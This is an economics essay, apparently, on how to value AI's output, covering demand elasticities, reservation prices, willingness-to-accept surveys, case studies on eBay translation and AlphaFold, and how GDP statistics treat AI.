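The pattern reverses when the 10% comes from a survey taken after adoption. If the elasticity is 2, people have already moved into the faster tasks, so a 10% share now means AI sped up tasks that took only about 2% of the old day. If the elasticity is 0, the tasks AI sped up must have shrunk from 36% of the day to 10%. The entries for an elasticity of 0 are also METR's two limits on the gain. The lower limit is the 8.7% uplift on old tasks, from a 10% share before AI, and the upper limit is the 40% uplift on new tasks, from a 10% share after AI.

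Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up work that people would not otherwise have done, which implies a high elasticity. In his example, he spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would otherwise take him eight hours. He seems to be doing 16 hours' work in an eight-hour day, and the uplift on new tasks is about 2. But his formula puts the gain in value at about 5% if the elasticity is 1 and about 1% if it is 2.

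Estimates for whole companies and countries depend on the same choice. Anthropic used Hulten's theorem, which in effect assumes an elasticity of 1, to calculate that its models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade. Anthropic later varied the elasticity between tasks within each occupation, and estimated 0.7 to 0.9 points with an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.2 to 2.6 points with an elasticity of 1.5.

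METR has another reason for thinking the 1.8-point estimate is probably too high. The roughly fivefold speedup behind it comes from the requests people chose to bring to Claude, but Anthropic applied it to all the work under the same official heading. Suppose a translator uses Claude to skim foreign news they used to ignore, and still translates contracts at the old speed. Anthropic's method would apply the fivefold speedup on news to the contracts too. METR argues that with enough switching of this kind within a heading, a speedup of any size is compatible with a very small gain in value.

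Counting output instead of hours can also overstate the value gained. In a July note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) considered an eightfold rise in code output among people who had spent half their time coding. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and their other work is 1, the researchers' overall uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. It would be lower still if some of the extra code were just more verbose.

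Better data could narrow these ranges. If researchers know how people divided their time before and after adopting AI, they can calculate the elasticity. Cunningham also proposes asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or adding a delay before each task, such as a minute of CAPTCHA puzzles, and seeing which ones they drop. A task that someone gives up to avoid a one-minute wait cannot be worth much to them, even if it would take a day by hand. The delay experiment would be cheap to run and would measure the part of the demand curve where Cadillac tasks lie.

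### When no number of hours is enough

These measures fail for work that no human could do. Suppose a medical researcher used to spend eight hours a day on tasks that AI does not speed up. The researcher now spends seven hours on those tasks and one hour using a model to identify patients' sex from retinal photographs. The old day's work takes eight hours with or without AI, so the uplift on old tasks is 1, meaning no gain. The new day's work could never be finished without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is infinite. The old-task measure ignores the retinal work and the new-task measure puts no upper limit on its value, so the actual gain could be any size.

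The work can still have a finite value, because buyers will pay only up to some maximum, called the reservation price. But we can't estimate that price from human hours.

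## Valuing a product that had no earlier price

A price index compares what a product cost last year with what it costs now, so a product that nobody could buy last year has no first price. In 1940 the British economist John Hicks suggested using the reservation price, which is the price just high enough to reduce demand to zero, as Diewert and Feenstra (2022) recount in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*. Buyers are in the same position whether a product is not on sale or costs so much that nobody buys it. An economist can therefore treat the product's arrival as a fall from the reservation price to the actual price, and measure the consumer surplus that the fall creates.

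Hicks was also working on rationing, which raises the same problem. A ration of two eggs a week has the same effect on purchases as a price at which people would choose to buy only two. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, points out that a product not yet invented is in effect rationed at zero.

Suppose AI writes a report that would cost $2,000 to produce by hand. Nobody would pay more than $50 for it, and buyers take 100,000 copies at $2. If demand is linear, each dollar off the price adds the same number of sales, and the consumer surplus is the area of a triangle. Its height is $48, the difference between the $50 maximum and the $2 price, and its width is 100,000 copies, so the surplus is ½ × $48 × 100,000, or $2.4 million. Valuing the reports at their hand-made cost would give a saving of $1,998 on each, or $199.8 million in total, which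 is about 83 times the actual surplus.

The first calculation does not use the $2,000 human cost. The surplus would be the same if a report took a person ten years or if no person could write it. Human cost matters only when it is below the reservation price. If people could write the report for $30, buyers would already have been purchasing about 41,700 of them, and AI would have cut the price from $30 instead of $50. The gain would then be $1.98 million, with $1.17 million from savings on replacement output and $0.82 million from AI-only reports.

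In the example, the last buyers to come in at $2 gain almost nothing, but the tenth of buyers who value the report most gain more than $43 each. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*, warn against judging a new good only by its least valuable uses. Cheap light and clean water go to uses that our great-grandparents would have found wasteful, but the more valuable uses became cheaper too, and the total gain can be enormous.

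### A price that nobody has charged

Sellers rarely charge anything close to the reservation price, so economists have to infer it from sales at lower prices. Suppose the seller charges $2.10 and loses 208 of its 100,000 sales. A straight line through the two points reaches zero sales at $50, which gives the surplus of $2.4 million. If the seller had lost 417 sales instead, the line would reach zero at $26 and the surplus would be $1.2 million. A difference of about 200 sales in 100,000 halves the estimate, and sales could easily vary by that much in an ordinary week.

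Hausman estimated a reservation price for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills introduced in 1989. He used sales data from several cities to estimate how purchases of each brand responded to its own price and to the prices of similar brands. The new cereal sold for $3.48 on average, and he put its reservation price at $7.14. Although General Mills already sold Cheerios and Honey-Nut Cheerios, he estimated that the third variety added a surplus of $78.1 million a year for the United States, or about 31 cents a person.

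Brands introduced in the previous ten years made up about a quarter of cereal sales. Hausman calculated that if they were all worth as much to buyers as this one, the official price index for cereal would be about 25% too high, because it leaves out what buyers gain when a new brand arrives.

Hausman acknowledged that nobody in his data had paid as much as $7.14. As a check, he drew a straight line that touched the estimated demand curve at the average price. If the true curve flattens out as sales grow, the line lies below it and gives a lower limit for the reservation price. That limit was between $5.55 and $5.94, still well above what shops charged.

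The surplus under such a line is the product's sales divided by twice its price elasticity, which is the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1%. For the AI report, a 5% price rise reduced purchases by about 0.2%, so the elasticity is about 0.042. Dividing sales of $200,000 by twice the elasticity, or about 0.083, gives $2.4 million again.

Timothy Bresnahan, in a comment printed with Hausman's study, doubted Hausman's estimate of even the observable part of the demand curve. To learn how buyers respond to price, an economist needs price changes caused by costs, not demand. Hausman assumed that when a brand's price moved in many cities at once, costs had caused it. Bresnahan objected that a national advertising campaign could also raise prices in many cities, and would raise sales too, so buyers would seem less sensitive to price than they are. The estimated demand curve would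 then be too steep and the estimated surplus too large.

The two also disagreed about competition. Hausman reasoned that General Mills could charge more for its other Cheerios because some of the customers it lost would switch to the new variety, so he cut the surplus to $66.8 million. Bresnahan replied that Hausman had held rivals' prices fixed, although a new product would normally lower them. He concluded that the value of the new cereal was still a puzzle.

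Bresnahan's first objection applies with more force to AI products. A better model and the news about it reach customers everywhere on the same day. If a company raises its price when it releases the model, sales may rise as well, and customers will seem barely sensitive to price.

### Working from the share of spending

In *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices*, Feenstra (1994) developed a method to account for new varieties among American imports without estimating their reservation prices. It needs only the share of spending that goes to new products and the elasticity of substitution between products.

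If the elasticity, σ, is the same for every pair of products at every price, each product has a weight of b × p^(1 − σ), where p is its price and b reflects how much buyers like it. A product's share of spending is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. The cost of living, meaning the least a buyer must spend to be equally well off, is that total raised to the power 1/(1 − σ).

The correction takes three steps:

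1. Let O be the sum of the weights of the old products and N the sum for the new ones. If the old prices stay the same, the cost of living is O^(1/(1 − σ)) before the new products arrive and (O + N)^(1/(1 − σ)) afterwards.
2. The first cost divided by the second is (O/(O + N))^(1/(1 − σ)).
3. O/(O + N) is the share of spending that still goes to old products. If new products take a share s, it equals 1 − s.

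The gain, as a fraction of total spending, is therefore (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)) − 1. When the share s is small, this is close to s/(σ − 1). The table gives the result for new products that account for 1% of spending, along with the lower limit from Hausman's straight line.

| Elasticity of substitution | Feenstra's gain | Straight-line lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 0.34% | 0.13% |
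| 10 | 0.11% | 0.05% |

A household that spends $50,000 a year, $500 of it on new products, gains about $168 if the elasticity is 4 and $505 if it is 2. A lower elasticity means the new products are less like anything the household could buy before, so the gain is larger.

Feenstra's formula uses a product's share of spending after it arrives, so it counts AI-only output, which Hulten's theorem values at zero. The full formula also allows for products that disappear. If new products take 1% of spending and the elasticity is 4, the gain is 0.34%, but it falls to 0.20% once the formula includes the loss of products that had 0.4% of spending the year before. This adjustment matters if AI services drive some human services off the market, because buyers who preferred the human version can no longer get it.

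The formula is simple because it rests on strong assumptions. Tastes must stay the same, buyers must choose the best mix at current prices, and purchases must rise in proportion to income. Under this kind of demand, somebody buys a little at any price, so the reservation price is infinite. The elasticity must therefore also be above 1, so that purchases shrink fast enough at high prices to keep the surplus finite.

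Hausman's main complaint about constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) demand was that it treats every pair of products as equally close substitutes, so Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios are no closer to Honey-Nut Cheerios than to Shredded Wheat. This makes a new variety look more distinctive than it is. On his cereal data, CES demand gave about three times as much consumer surplus as his own model.

Diewert and Feenstra made a similar comparison with three years of frozen juice sales at a shop near Chicago. Feenstra's method gave gains about six times as large as those from a more flexible model, although they had expected a ratio of about two. They still consider Feenstra's method more practical for statistical agencies, because the flexible model is much harder to estimate.

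For very cheap AI output, Feenstra's formula can instead understate the value. Buyers spend $200,000 on the AI reports, and at an elasticity of 2 the formula gives a surplus of roughly $200,000, a twelfth of the $2.4 million in the example. The formula assumes that buyers are fairly sensitive to price, but people who would pay $30 for a report hardly care whether it costs $2 or $2.10. A free chatbot has no share of spending, so the formula gives it no value.

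### Paying people to go without

Another approach is to ask users for the lowest payment they would take to give up a service, which is called their willingness to accept. Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that this amount equals consumer surplus, because someone who gives up a service also stops paying for it. A subscriber who values a chatbot at $50 a month and pays $20 should agree to give it up for anything over $30 a month.

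Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers proposed large online experiments of this kind in 2019 to value free digital services. With two other economists, they developed GDP-B, a measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to what GDP records. Brynjolfsson (2025) explains that, following Hicks, GDP-B gives free goods an estimated price and measures a new good's contribution to growth starting from its reservation price. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) estimate in *GDP-B* that counting the gains from Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that counting improvements in smartphones would add about 0.63 points.

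Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the approach to chatbots. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month starting the next morning in exchange for a payment. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of people who refused at each amount. The area under the curve up to $500 is the average willingness to accept, which they multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months to estimate the total annual value.

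| Survey | Respondents | Average per month | Median per month | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1,491 | $98 | $3.39 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 1,908 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 million | $172 billion |

A third survey, of 2,000 people in July 2026, raised the total to $183 billion. Nguyen attributes this increase to growth in the number of users, because the average user's valuation had fallen slightly since March. An earlier, widely quoted figure of $97 billion for 2024 used the same $98 average but only 82 million users, according to *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025). Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson, who compare the $97 billion with the roughly $7 billion that the main AI companies earned from generative AI in the United States.

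A minority of users account for most of the total surplus. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11 or less. If everyone had valued it at $11, the surplus would have been $16 billion instead of $172 billion. Another 12% refused even $500, but the calculation treats them as if they would have accepted that amount. If they had all required $1,000, the average would have risen by $60 a month and the national total by $83 billion. The $500 cap is conservative, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues say, but it also makes the total depend heavily on the highest offer.

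Other features of the surveys probably raise the estimate. The choice was hypothetical, whereas the Facebook and smartphone experiments gave participants a reason to answer truthfully. People also tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it.

The respondents, who came from an online survey platform, may be keener on AI than most users. About a quarter said that they or their employer paid for a subscription. If that share held for the 56% of American adults who use generative AI, about 14% of adults would have a paid subscription. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, examined card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Subscriptions bought by employers explain part of the gap, but perhaps not all.

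People can value AI highly and still spend little on subscriptions. Egan and colleagues found that consumers care much less about which provider they use than about having AI at all. Someone who would want $100 to give up every chatbot for a month might refuse to pay $20 for any one of them, because a rival is free. The survey therefore has to ask about all AI tools together. Egan and colleagues also expect competition to let consumers keep a large share of the surplus.

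Habits also complicate the estimate. Bresnahan and Gordon argue that people who live in today's spread-out suburbs would overstate what cars were worth when they were first introduced, because losing cars now would leave them very badly off, while their grandparents could walk to the shops. An office worker who has let their spreadsheet skills lapse since 2024 may now want more money to give up AI than they ever gained from it. Some of the rise from $98 to $124.50 may reflect this dependence, though the models also improved over the same months.

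The $172 billion covers replacement output as well as AI-only output. One user might want $100 to give up AI tools because they would otherwise pay a tutor, and another because they would go without lessons. Separating the two would also require asking people what they would do instead. METR has also asked people about giving up AI tools, but its question was about their work.

### When the buyer is a business

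Nearly half of the respondents in March 2026 used AI for their jobs, and for them the question is ambiguous. An employee who gets the same salary with or without AI might give it up for $20, even if the employer would lose thousands of dollars' worth of work. Another might want $500 because they would have to stay late every evening without it. Neither amount measures what the tool is worth to the employer. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) similarly distinguish what households get from AI, which these surveys aim to capture, from firms' use of it as an input to something else they sell.

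A business would naturally ask how much lower its profit would be without the tool, once it had reorganised the work. Suppose a consultancy buys 1,000 of the $2 reports each month. Without them it would lose $8,000 in fees but save $3,000 in staff time, so the reports are worth $5,000 to the firm. It pays $2,000 for them and keeps a surplus of $3,000.

Even an accurate answer to this question can misstate the tool's value to the whole economy. If the $8,000 comes from clients who would otherwise have hired a rival, much of the consultancy's gain is the rival's loss. If competition forces the consultancy to cut its fees by $3,000, its profit is no higher than before and its clients get the surplus. An economist who then asked the clients what the cheaper advice was worth to them, and added the consultancy's original $3,000, would count the same gain twice.

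Feenstra's formula can make the interviews unnecessary. Diewert and Feenstra note that the same mathematics can describe a firm's production, with output replacing the buyer's well-being and s becoming the share of the firm's costs spent on new inputs. If AI tools make up 1% of costs and the elasticity of substitution between inputs is 4, the cost of producing each unit falls by about 0.3%.

Few countries could currently supply the 1%. Coyle and Poquiz report that statistical agencies do not collect data on which AI services firms buy, and that surveys typically record whether a firm has adopted AI but not how much it spends on it. Much of this AI also comes inside other products, so a company that gets its AI features as part of Microsoft 365 may have no separate price to report.

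## Cases where the results can be checked

Economists can look at what happened after a piece of AI work was produced, even when nobody can say how long people would have taken to do it or what they would have paid for it. A marketplace that translates its listings can count its foreign sales, and biologists can count the experiments that follow a prediction. The value of the output is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, though a good comparison is hard to find.

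### Translation and foreign sales

*Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that people use Google to translate about a trillion words a month, or roughly 33 billion a day. *Why There Are About 333,000 Professional Translators and Interpreters in the World* (2013) estimates the size of the human workforce, and CSA Research's *Translation Industry Headed for a “Future Shock” Scenario* puts the average translator's output at 2,684 words a day. If all 333,000 people translated full time at that rate, they would produce about 0.9 billion words a day. Google's volume is about 37 times as large.

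These inputs are old and rough. The head count relies on a formula that predicts the size of a country's translation industry from its national income. Google reported a volume of more than 100 billion words a day in 2016, so it has probably changed what it counts. Still, people could match the machine only if the true human total were at least 37 times the estimate.

Most of those translated words leave no result that an economist could trace. The phrase people translate most often, for example, is "thank you", and nobody records what a tourist gains from saying it. But eBay records every sale, so economists can trace the results of translation there.

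*Machine Translation for Global E-Commerce on eBay* (Guha and Heger, 2014) reports that in 2014 eBay was machine-translating about 820 million characters a day in Russian, Spanish and Portuguese. At six characters a word, that is a day's work for about 51,000 translators, and shoppers needed the results while they searched. A member of eBay's language team wrote in Slator that some listings were online for only a day.

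Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu measured how better translation affected sales on eBay in *Does machine translation affect international trade?* In 2014, eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own system for translating item titles, starting with English and Spanish for trade between the United States and Latin America. eBay exports between the countries where the new system was available rose by 10.9%.

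According to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, the increase in sales was larger for items with longer titles, by 1.06% for each additional word. This supports the view that translation caused the increase, because shoppers need more help with long titles, whereas a general rise in Latin American demand should have lifted sales of items with short titles too.

Buyers already had Bing's translations before the switch, so the 10.9% is the effect of improving machine translation. Brynjolfsson described the study as comparing trade with and without machine translation. Expert reviewers accepted 82% of the Spanish titles before the switch and 90% after it. Having some translation instead of none may well have a larger effect.

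Higher sales are not the same as added value, though. Suppose exports on one route rise from $100 million to $110.9 million, and the extra goods cost the sellers $8 million to buy and ship. The sellers and eBay gain $2.9 million between them. Buyers also gain some consumer surplus, and local shops lose some profit when their customers switch to eBay.

### AlphaFold and the experiments that followed

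A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

Google DeepMind says that its AlphaFold database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures has potentially saved hundreds of millions of years of research. According to VentureBeat, a similar claim was based on each structure taking one PhD and $100,000 to solve. At that price the database would be worth $20 trillion, a sixth of the world's annual income. But laboratories had solved only about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Without AlphaFold, they would have solved almost none of the 200 million,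 so it cannot have saved the years that solving them all would have taken.

How scientists used the predictions is a better guide to their value. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (October 2026) tracks new and active ideas in structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025. It suggests that AlphaFold produced new concepts only within a fairly small group of computational researchers, but more broadly revived nearly dormant research by supplying structures that laboratories had been unable to solve.

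Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, studied experiments on 530,495 proteins. AlphaFold predicts some proteins much more confidently than others, so they compared how research on each changed after AlphaFold's release. For a protein that AlphaFold could predict with high confidence throughout, laboratories deposited 41% more experimental structures in the public archive. Follow-up work on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. Many of these experiments showed a protein in a different shape or attached to another molecule, such as a drug, which a single predicted structure does not show. The number of proteins whose structures were solved for the first time did not increase.

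Hill and Stein counted all experimental structures and found almost no change in the total. Both results could be true if laboratories shifted their effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. For example, if they had been solving 100 structures a year in each group, they might now solve 117 for well-predicted proteins and 83 for poorly predicted ones. The well-predicted group would be 41% ahead, but the total would still be 200.

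If this explanation were right and laboratories had moved towards well-predicted proteins, AlphaFold's average confidence in the proteins they solve should have risen. Hill and Stein found that it barely changed, and if anything fell by about a point on a 100-point scale, so the difference between the two studies remains hard to explain.

It is also unclear whether AlphaFold has led laboratories to study more unfamiliar proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked the share of experimental work that went to proteins unlike any solved before. That share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold's release it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. Mohnen and Gans, by contrast, found fewer first structures from new protein families.

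Sun and colleagues' comparison depends on the assumption that the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line. If it would have levelled off anyway, AlphaFold deserves less credit. They did check papers that do not cite AlphaFold, and found no such break in the trend. But researchers working on unfamiliar proteins have the most reason to use and cite AlphaFold, so the two groups of papers would differ even if the tool had not changed anyone's choice of protein.

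Hill and Stein show how a prediction can help with an unfamiliar protein. In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. This is much easier if they can start from a model of a similar shape. By early 2024, among crystal structures with a reported starting model, that model was an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the proteins with no close relative of known structure, compared with about 10% of those with one.

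These figures allow a rough estimate of the direct savings. Laboratories solve about 8,500 distinct structures a year, roughly three-quarters of them by X-ray crystallography. Nearly 90% of those use a starting model, and since AlphaFold's release about 9% of the reported models have come from it, or around 500 structures a year. If a prediction saved half the $100,000 cost of each structure, the total would be about $25 million a year, a tiny fraction of $20 trillion. The estimate leaves out other experimental methods and, more importantly, research that uses a predicted structure without determining it experimentally.

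### From structures to papers and patents

To measure that wider research, Hill and Stein used proteins whose structures were already known as a comparison group, because AlphaFold added little to what scientists knew about them. These proteins made up about 8% of the sample. After AlphaFold's release, papers on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on solved ones. By 2024 the difference was 35% to 40%. The count excludes papers that report experimental structures, so it mostly reflects research into what proteins do.

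One of these papers came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which was studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. The team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for Tmem81, a protein whose structure had not been solved, led them to suspect that it joined two other sperm proteins to form a complex that recognised Bouncer. Further experiments confirmed this. It would have been hard to price the Tmem81 prediction in advance, because the protein's role in reproduction was unknown.

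The 16% to 25% does not mean that biology as a whole produced that many more papers, because a scientist who drops a solved protein to work on an unsolved one widens the gap without adding to the total. The new research may still be more valuable if the old protein had already received plenty of attention, but a count of papers does not measure its value.

The benefits had not yet reached early drug development. Hill and Stein found no clear rise in tests of candidate drugs against the newly predicted proteins, although the margin of error was wide and companies often keep such tests private. Knowing a protein's shape also does not establish that the protein causes a disease. Drugs normally take 10 to 15 years to develop, so data ending in 2024 could not show much about AlphaFold's eventual effect on medicine.

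In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) compared work that builds on AlphaFold with other structural biology. They found that patents were 22.6% to 34.2% more likely to cite the papers and researchers that built on AlphaFold. Researchers who used it also submitted experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate.

AlphaFold's apparent value to inventors also depends on what it is compared with. Work that builds on it had an advantage in patents over ordinary structural biology, but work based on other leading methods in the field had a similar advantage. The study adjusts for researchers' earlier records, but cannot rule out that ambitious laboratories adopted AlphaFold sooner and would have done well anyway.

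### Predictions that nobody has used

Another Google DeepMind model, GNoME, predicts which combinations of elements would form stable crystals. In 2023 the company announced 2.2 million new crystal structures, more than any laboratory could have examined by hand. It considered about 380,000 of them the most stable, and likened the overall result to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri looked through part of the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some were minor variations on known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for most practical purposes.

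Google DeepMind could cite 736 of GNoME's predicted structures that other researchers had made independently. These crystals are good evidence that GNoME's predictions can be right, but because people made them without its help, they are poor evidence that it changed anything. The better test would count how many of the remaining crystals somebody makes because GNoME suggested them, and how many of those outperform a material already in use. Such tests are slow, so longer lists of predictions leave more of the work to be done in the laboratory.

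AlphaFold's predictions could more easily be useful because its proteins exist in living things, and biologists already had questions about many of them. A predicted crystal may have no use, even if the prediction is correct.

### Proofs without a price

Mathematics has the reverse problem. A computer can check a proof completely, but this says nothing about what the proof is worth.

In 2026 AI proved both the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science that Subhash Khot posed in 2002. People had tried for decades to settle both without success. Masullo's draft on the Riemann hypothesis suggests that this does not mean they never could have. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying that the AI proof uses a completely new construction. People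 may not have been close to finding that proof, but they might have found a different one.

Neither proof has a market price. The $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis is only what its sponsor was willing to pay. National accounts would record the research at its cost, which could be small even if the theorem were very useful.

Another way to value a proof is to ask what people do differently once they have it. Suppose a programmer wants to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard, which would almost certainly rule out a fast method for doing so. If the conjecture were proved, a researcher who would have spent a year looking for such a method could do something else, and the value of that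 year would be part of the value of the proof.

Even this benefit is smaller than it appears, because computer scientists had known of the implication for about two decades. Those who already believed the conjecture had little reason to keep looking. Similarly, mathematicians had derived many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. The proof turned those results into theorems, but people who already relied on them may not do anything differently.

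Terence Tao and other Fields medalists object to counting solved problems at all. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that the real goal is understanding and that solutions are only a proxy for it. A failed attempt can also add to understanding. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer proved only part of Fermat's last theorem, but his work on it helped to create modern algebra.

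If the medallists are right, a better measure of the Riemann proof would be whether mathematicians learn methods from its 17 million lines of code and use them elsewhere. This could take many years to find out, and it would be hard to tell how much they would have learned by continuing to work on the problem themselves.

### Why the measured effects may mislead

A major advantage of outcome studies over estimates based on human labour is that they can show when a technology has had no benefit. Two hundred million predicted structures represent the same number of researcher-years whether or not anyone uses them. Outcome studies can also measure gains to people who never chose the technology. A seller in Ohio may get more orders from Mexico without knowing that eBay translates their listings, so a survey of what sellers would pay for translation would miss the gain.

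The measured effect of AI depends on when the study ends. Hill and Stein found that papers on the function of newly predicted proteins increased quickly, while papers on their role in disease increased only from about 2023. A study that stopped in 2022 would have missed the second increase. Brynjolfsson argues that AI can lower measured productivity at first, while companies spend time and money reorganising around it. An early study might then report a loss from a technology that later raises productivity.

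Comparison groups will often be harder to find than they were for eBay and AlphaFold. eBay introduced its system for one pair of languages first, and AlphaFold arrived when scientists already knew some structures but not others. A single theorem has no comparison group, and a new chatbot usually reaches everyone at once. The chatbot's developer could create a comparison group by giving randomly chosen customers access a few months early, although this would miss effects that spread from one group to the other.

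The cases that economists study are also unlikely to be typical. Hill and Stein chose AlphaFold partly because it arrived early, did a clearly defined job and mattered to science. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors chose translation because it could affect trade without many other changes to the business, and he warns against assuming that other uses of AI will have such clear benefits. Suppose a company tries 20 uses of AI, and one raises sales by 10.9% while the rest have no effect. The average effect is about 0.5%, but economists are most likely to study the one success. They could reduce this bias by choosing which projects to follow before anyone knows the results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

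## What GDP statistics record

Studies of results follow one use of AI at a time, whereas GDP covers the whole economy. Statisticians can reach the same GDP total by adding up every producer's value added or by adding up what final users spend. Households spend on consumption, governments on public services, firms on lasting assets such as machines and software, and foreigners on exports; statisticians then subtract imports. Both methods rely on prices or, where nobody charges one, on costs. How much AI-only output GDP includes depends mainly on who uses that output.

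### Four kinds of user

When a household pays $20 a month for a chatbot, statisticians record $20 of consumption, whether the household uses it for work it once paid for or for work it would never have bought. If the chatbot comes from abroad, they also subtract the $20 as an import, so a British subscription to an American service adds almost nothing to British GDP.

GDP treats a firm's purchases differently. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives an example from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP. A software designer pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a program to a client for $100. The AI company's value added is $25 and the designer's is $75, so GDP includes the full $100. If the client would never have ordered the program at the price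 of handwritten code, all $100 is AI-only output.

Now suppose the designer spends the $25 on AI background research before meetings and sells nothing extra. The AI company's value added rises by $25, the designer's falls by $25, and GDP stays the same. A firm's spending on AI inputs therefore adds nothing to GDP unless its customers buy more or pay more.

If a firm makes something it will use for years, statisticians count it as investment even though nobody buys it. In another of BEA's examples, a telecommunications company develops its own AI customer service software. Statisticians record $50 of research and $50 of software, and GDP rises by $100. Since there is no sale price, they generally value such assets at the cost of making them.

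GDP does not count free use of AI as household consumption. Coyle and Poquiz report that in 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so fewer than one user in 25 was paying for it. GDP also excludes the $172 billion of consumer surplus estimated from surveys, even the part that goes to paying users.

BEA has tested a way to include free services in GDP. BEA's *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity* describes a working paper that treats free content as barter, with users getting the content in exchange for receiving advertising or marketing. Counting it would have raised annual GDP growth by 0.09 percentage points from 1995 to 2022 and by 0.22 points from 2022 to 2025. BEA thinks AI probably explains the larger effect after 2022. Even if AI explains the whole difference, it added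 only about 0.13 points to annual growth. The method also counts a translated thank-you note and a translated contract in the same way.

People also use AI to produce things for themselves, such as a holiday plan or a letter to a landlord. SemiAnalysis cites a test that the economist Margaret Reid proposed in 1934, under which work is productive if a person could pay someone else to do it. Much of what people do with AI at home would pass this test, but GDP excludes it, along with unpaid cooking and childcare.

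### The argument about dark output

SemiAnalysis argued in May 2026 that GDP statistics could miss most of what AI produces. It divides this "dark output" into substitution, where AI does work that people used to do, and new work that was previously too expensive. It expects new work to become by far the larger category. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells Tokenomics, a data product that tracks which tasks AI could take over. The product's headline figure of $1.5 trillion measures the cost of labour exposed to AI, not missing GDP.

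SemiAnalysis gives the example of a firm that used to buy a human resources (HR) service for $10,000 and now does the work itself with $10 of AI. It concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. To test this, suppose the firm is a furniture maker that sells $100,000 of furniture to households and buys no other inputs:

| Value added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | $90,000 | $99,990 |
| HR company | $10,000 | $0 |
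| AI company | $0 | $10 |
| GDP | $100,000 | $100,000 |

GDP does not fall, because the furniture maker's value added rises by $9,990 and the AI company's by $10, together offsetting the HR company's loss. Income has moved from the HR company's staff and owners to the furniture maker's profits, but this large change doesn't show up in total GDP.

Competition might then force the furniture maker to cut its prices by a total of $9,990. GDP at current prices would fall by that amount. But statisticians can track furniture prices fairly well, and once they adjusted for the cheaper furniture, real GDP would be the same as before.

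SemiAnalysis's conclusion can hold when the buyer is a government because, as Coyle and Poquiz point out, statisticians often value public services at the cost of providing them. If a ministry replaces the $10,000 service with $10 of AI, its recorded output falls by $9,990 unless it spends the saving on something else.

For a household, the result depends on what happens to the money and on the deflator. Suppose a family used to pay a tutor $10,000 a year and now gets equally good lessons from a $10 AI service. Real GDP here is measured at the old prices:

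| The other $9,990 | GDP at current prices | Real GDP, if the deflator includes the price fall | Real GDP, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family spends it elsewhere | No change | Up $9,990 | No change |
| Nobody spends it | Down $9,990 | No change | Down $9,990 |

If the family spends the money on a new kitchen, it has the kitchen and the same lessons as before. Real GDP should rise, and it stays flat only because the deflator is wrong. GDP falls only if the deflator is wrong and the money goes unspent. That can happen in a recession, but a household that saves on one service usually spends much of the money on something else.

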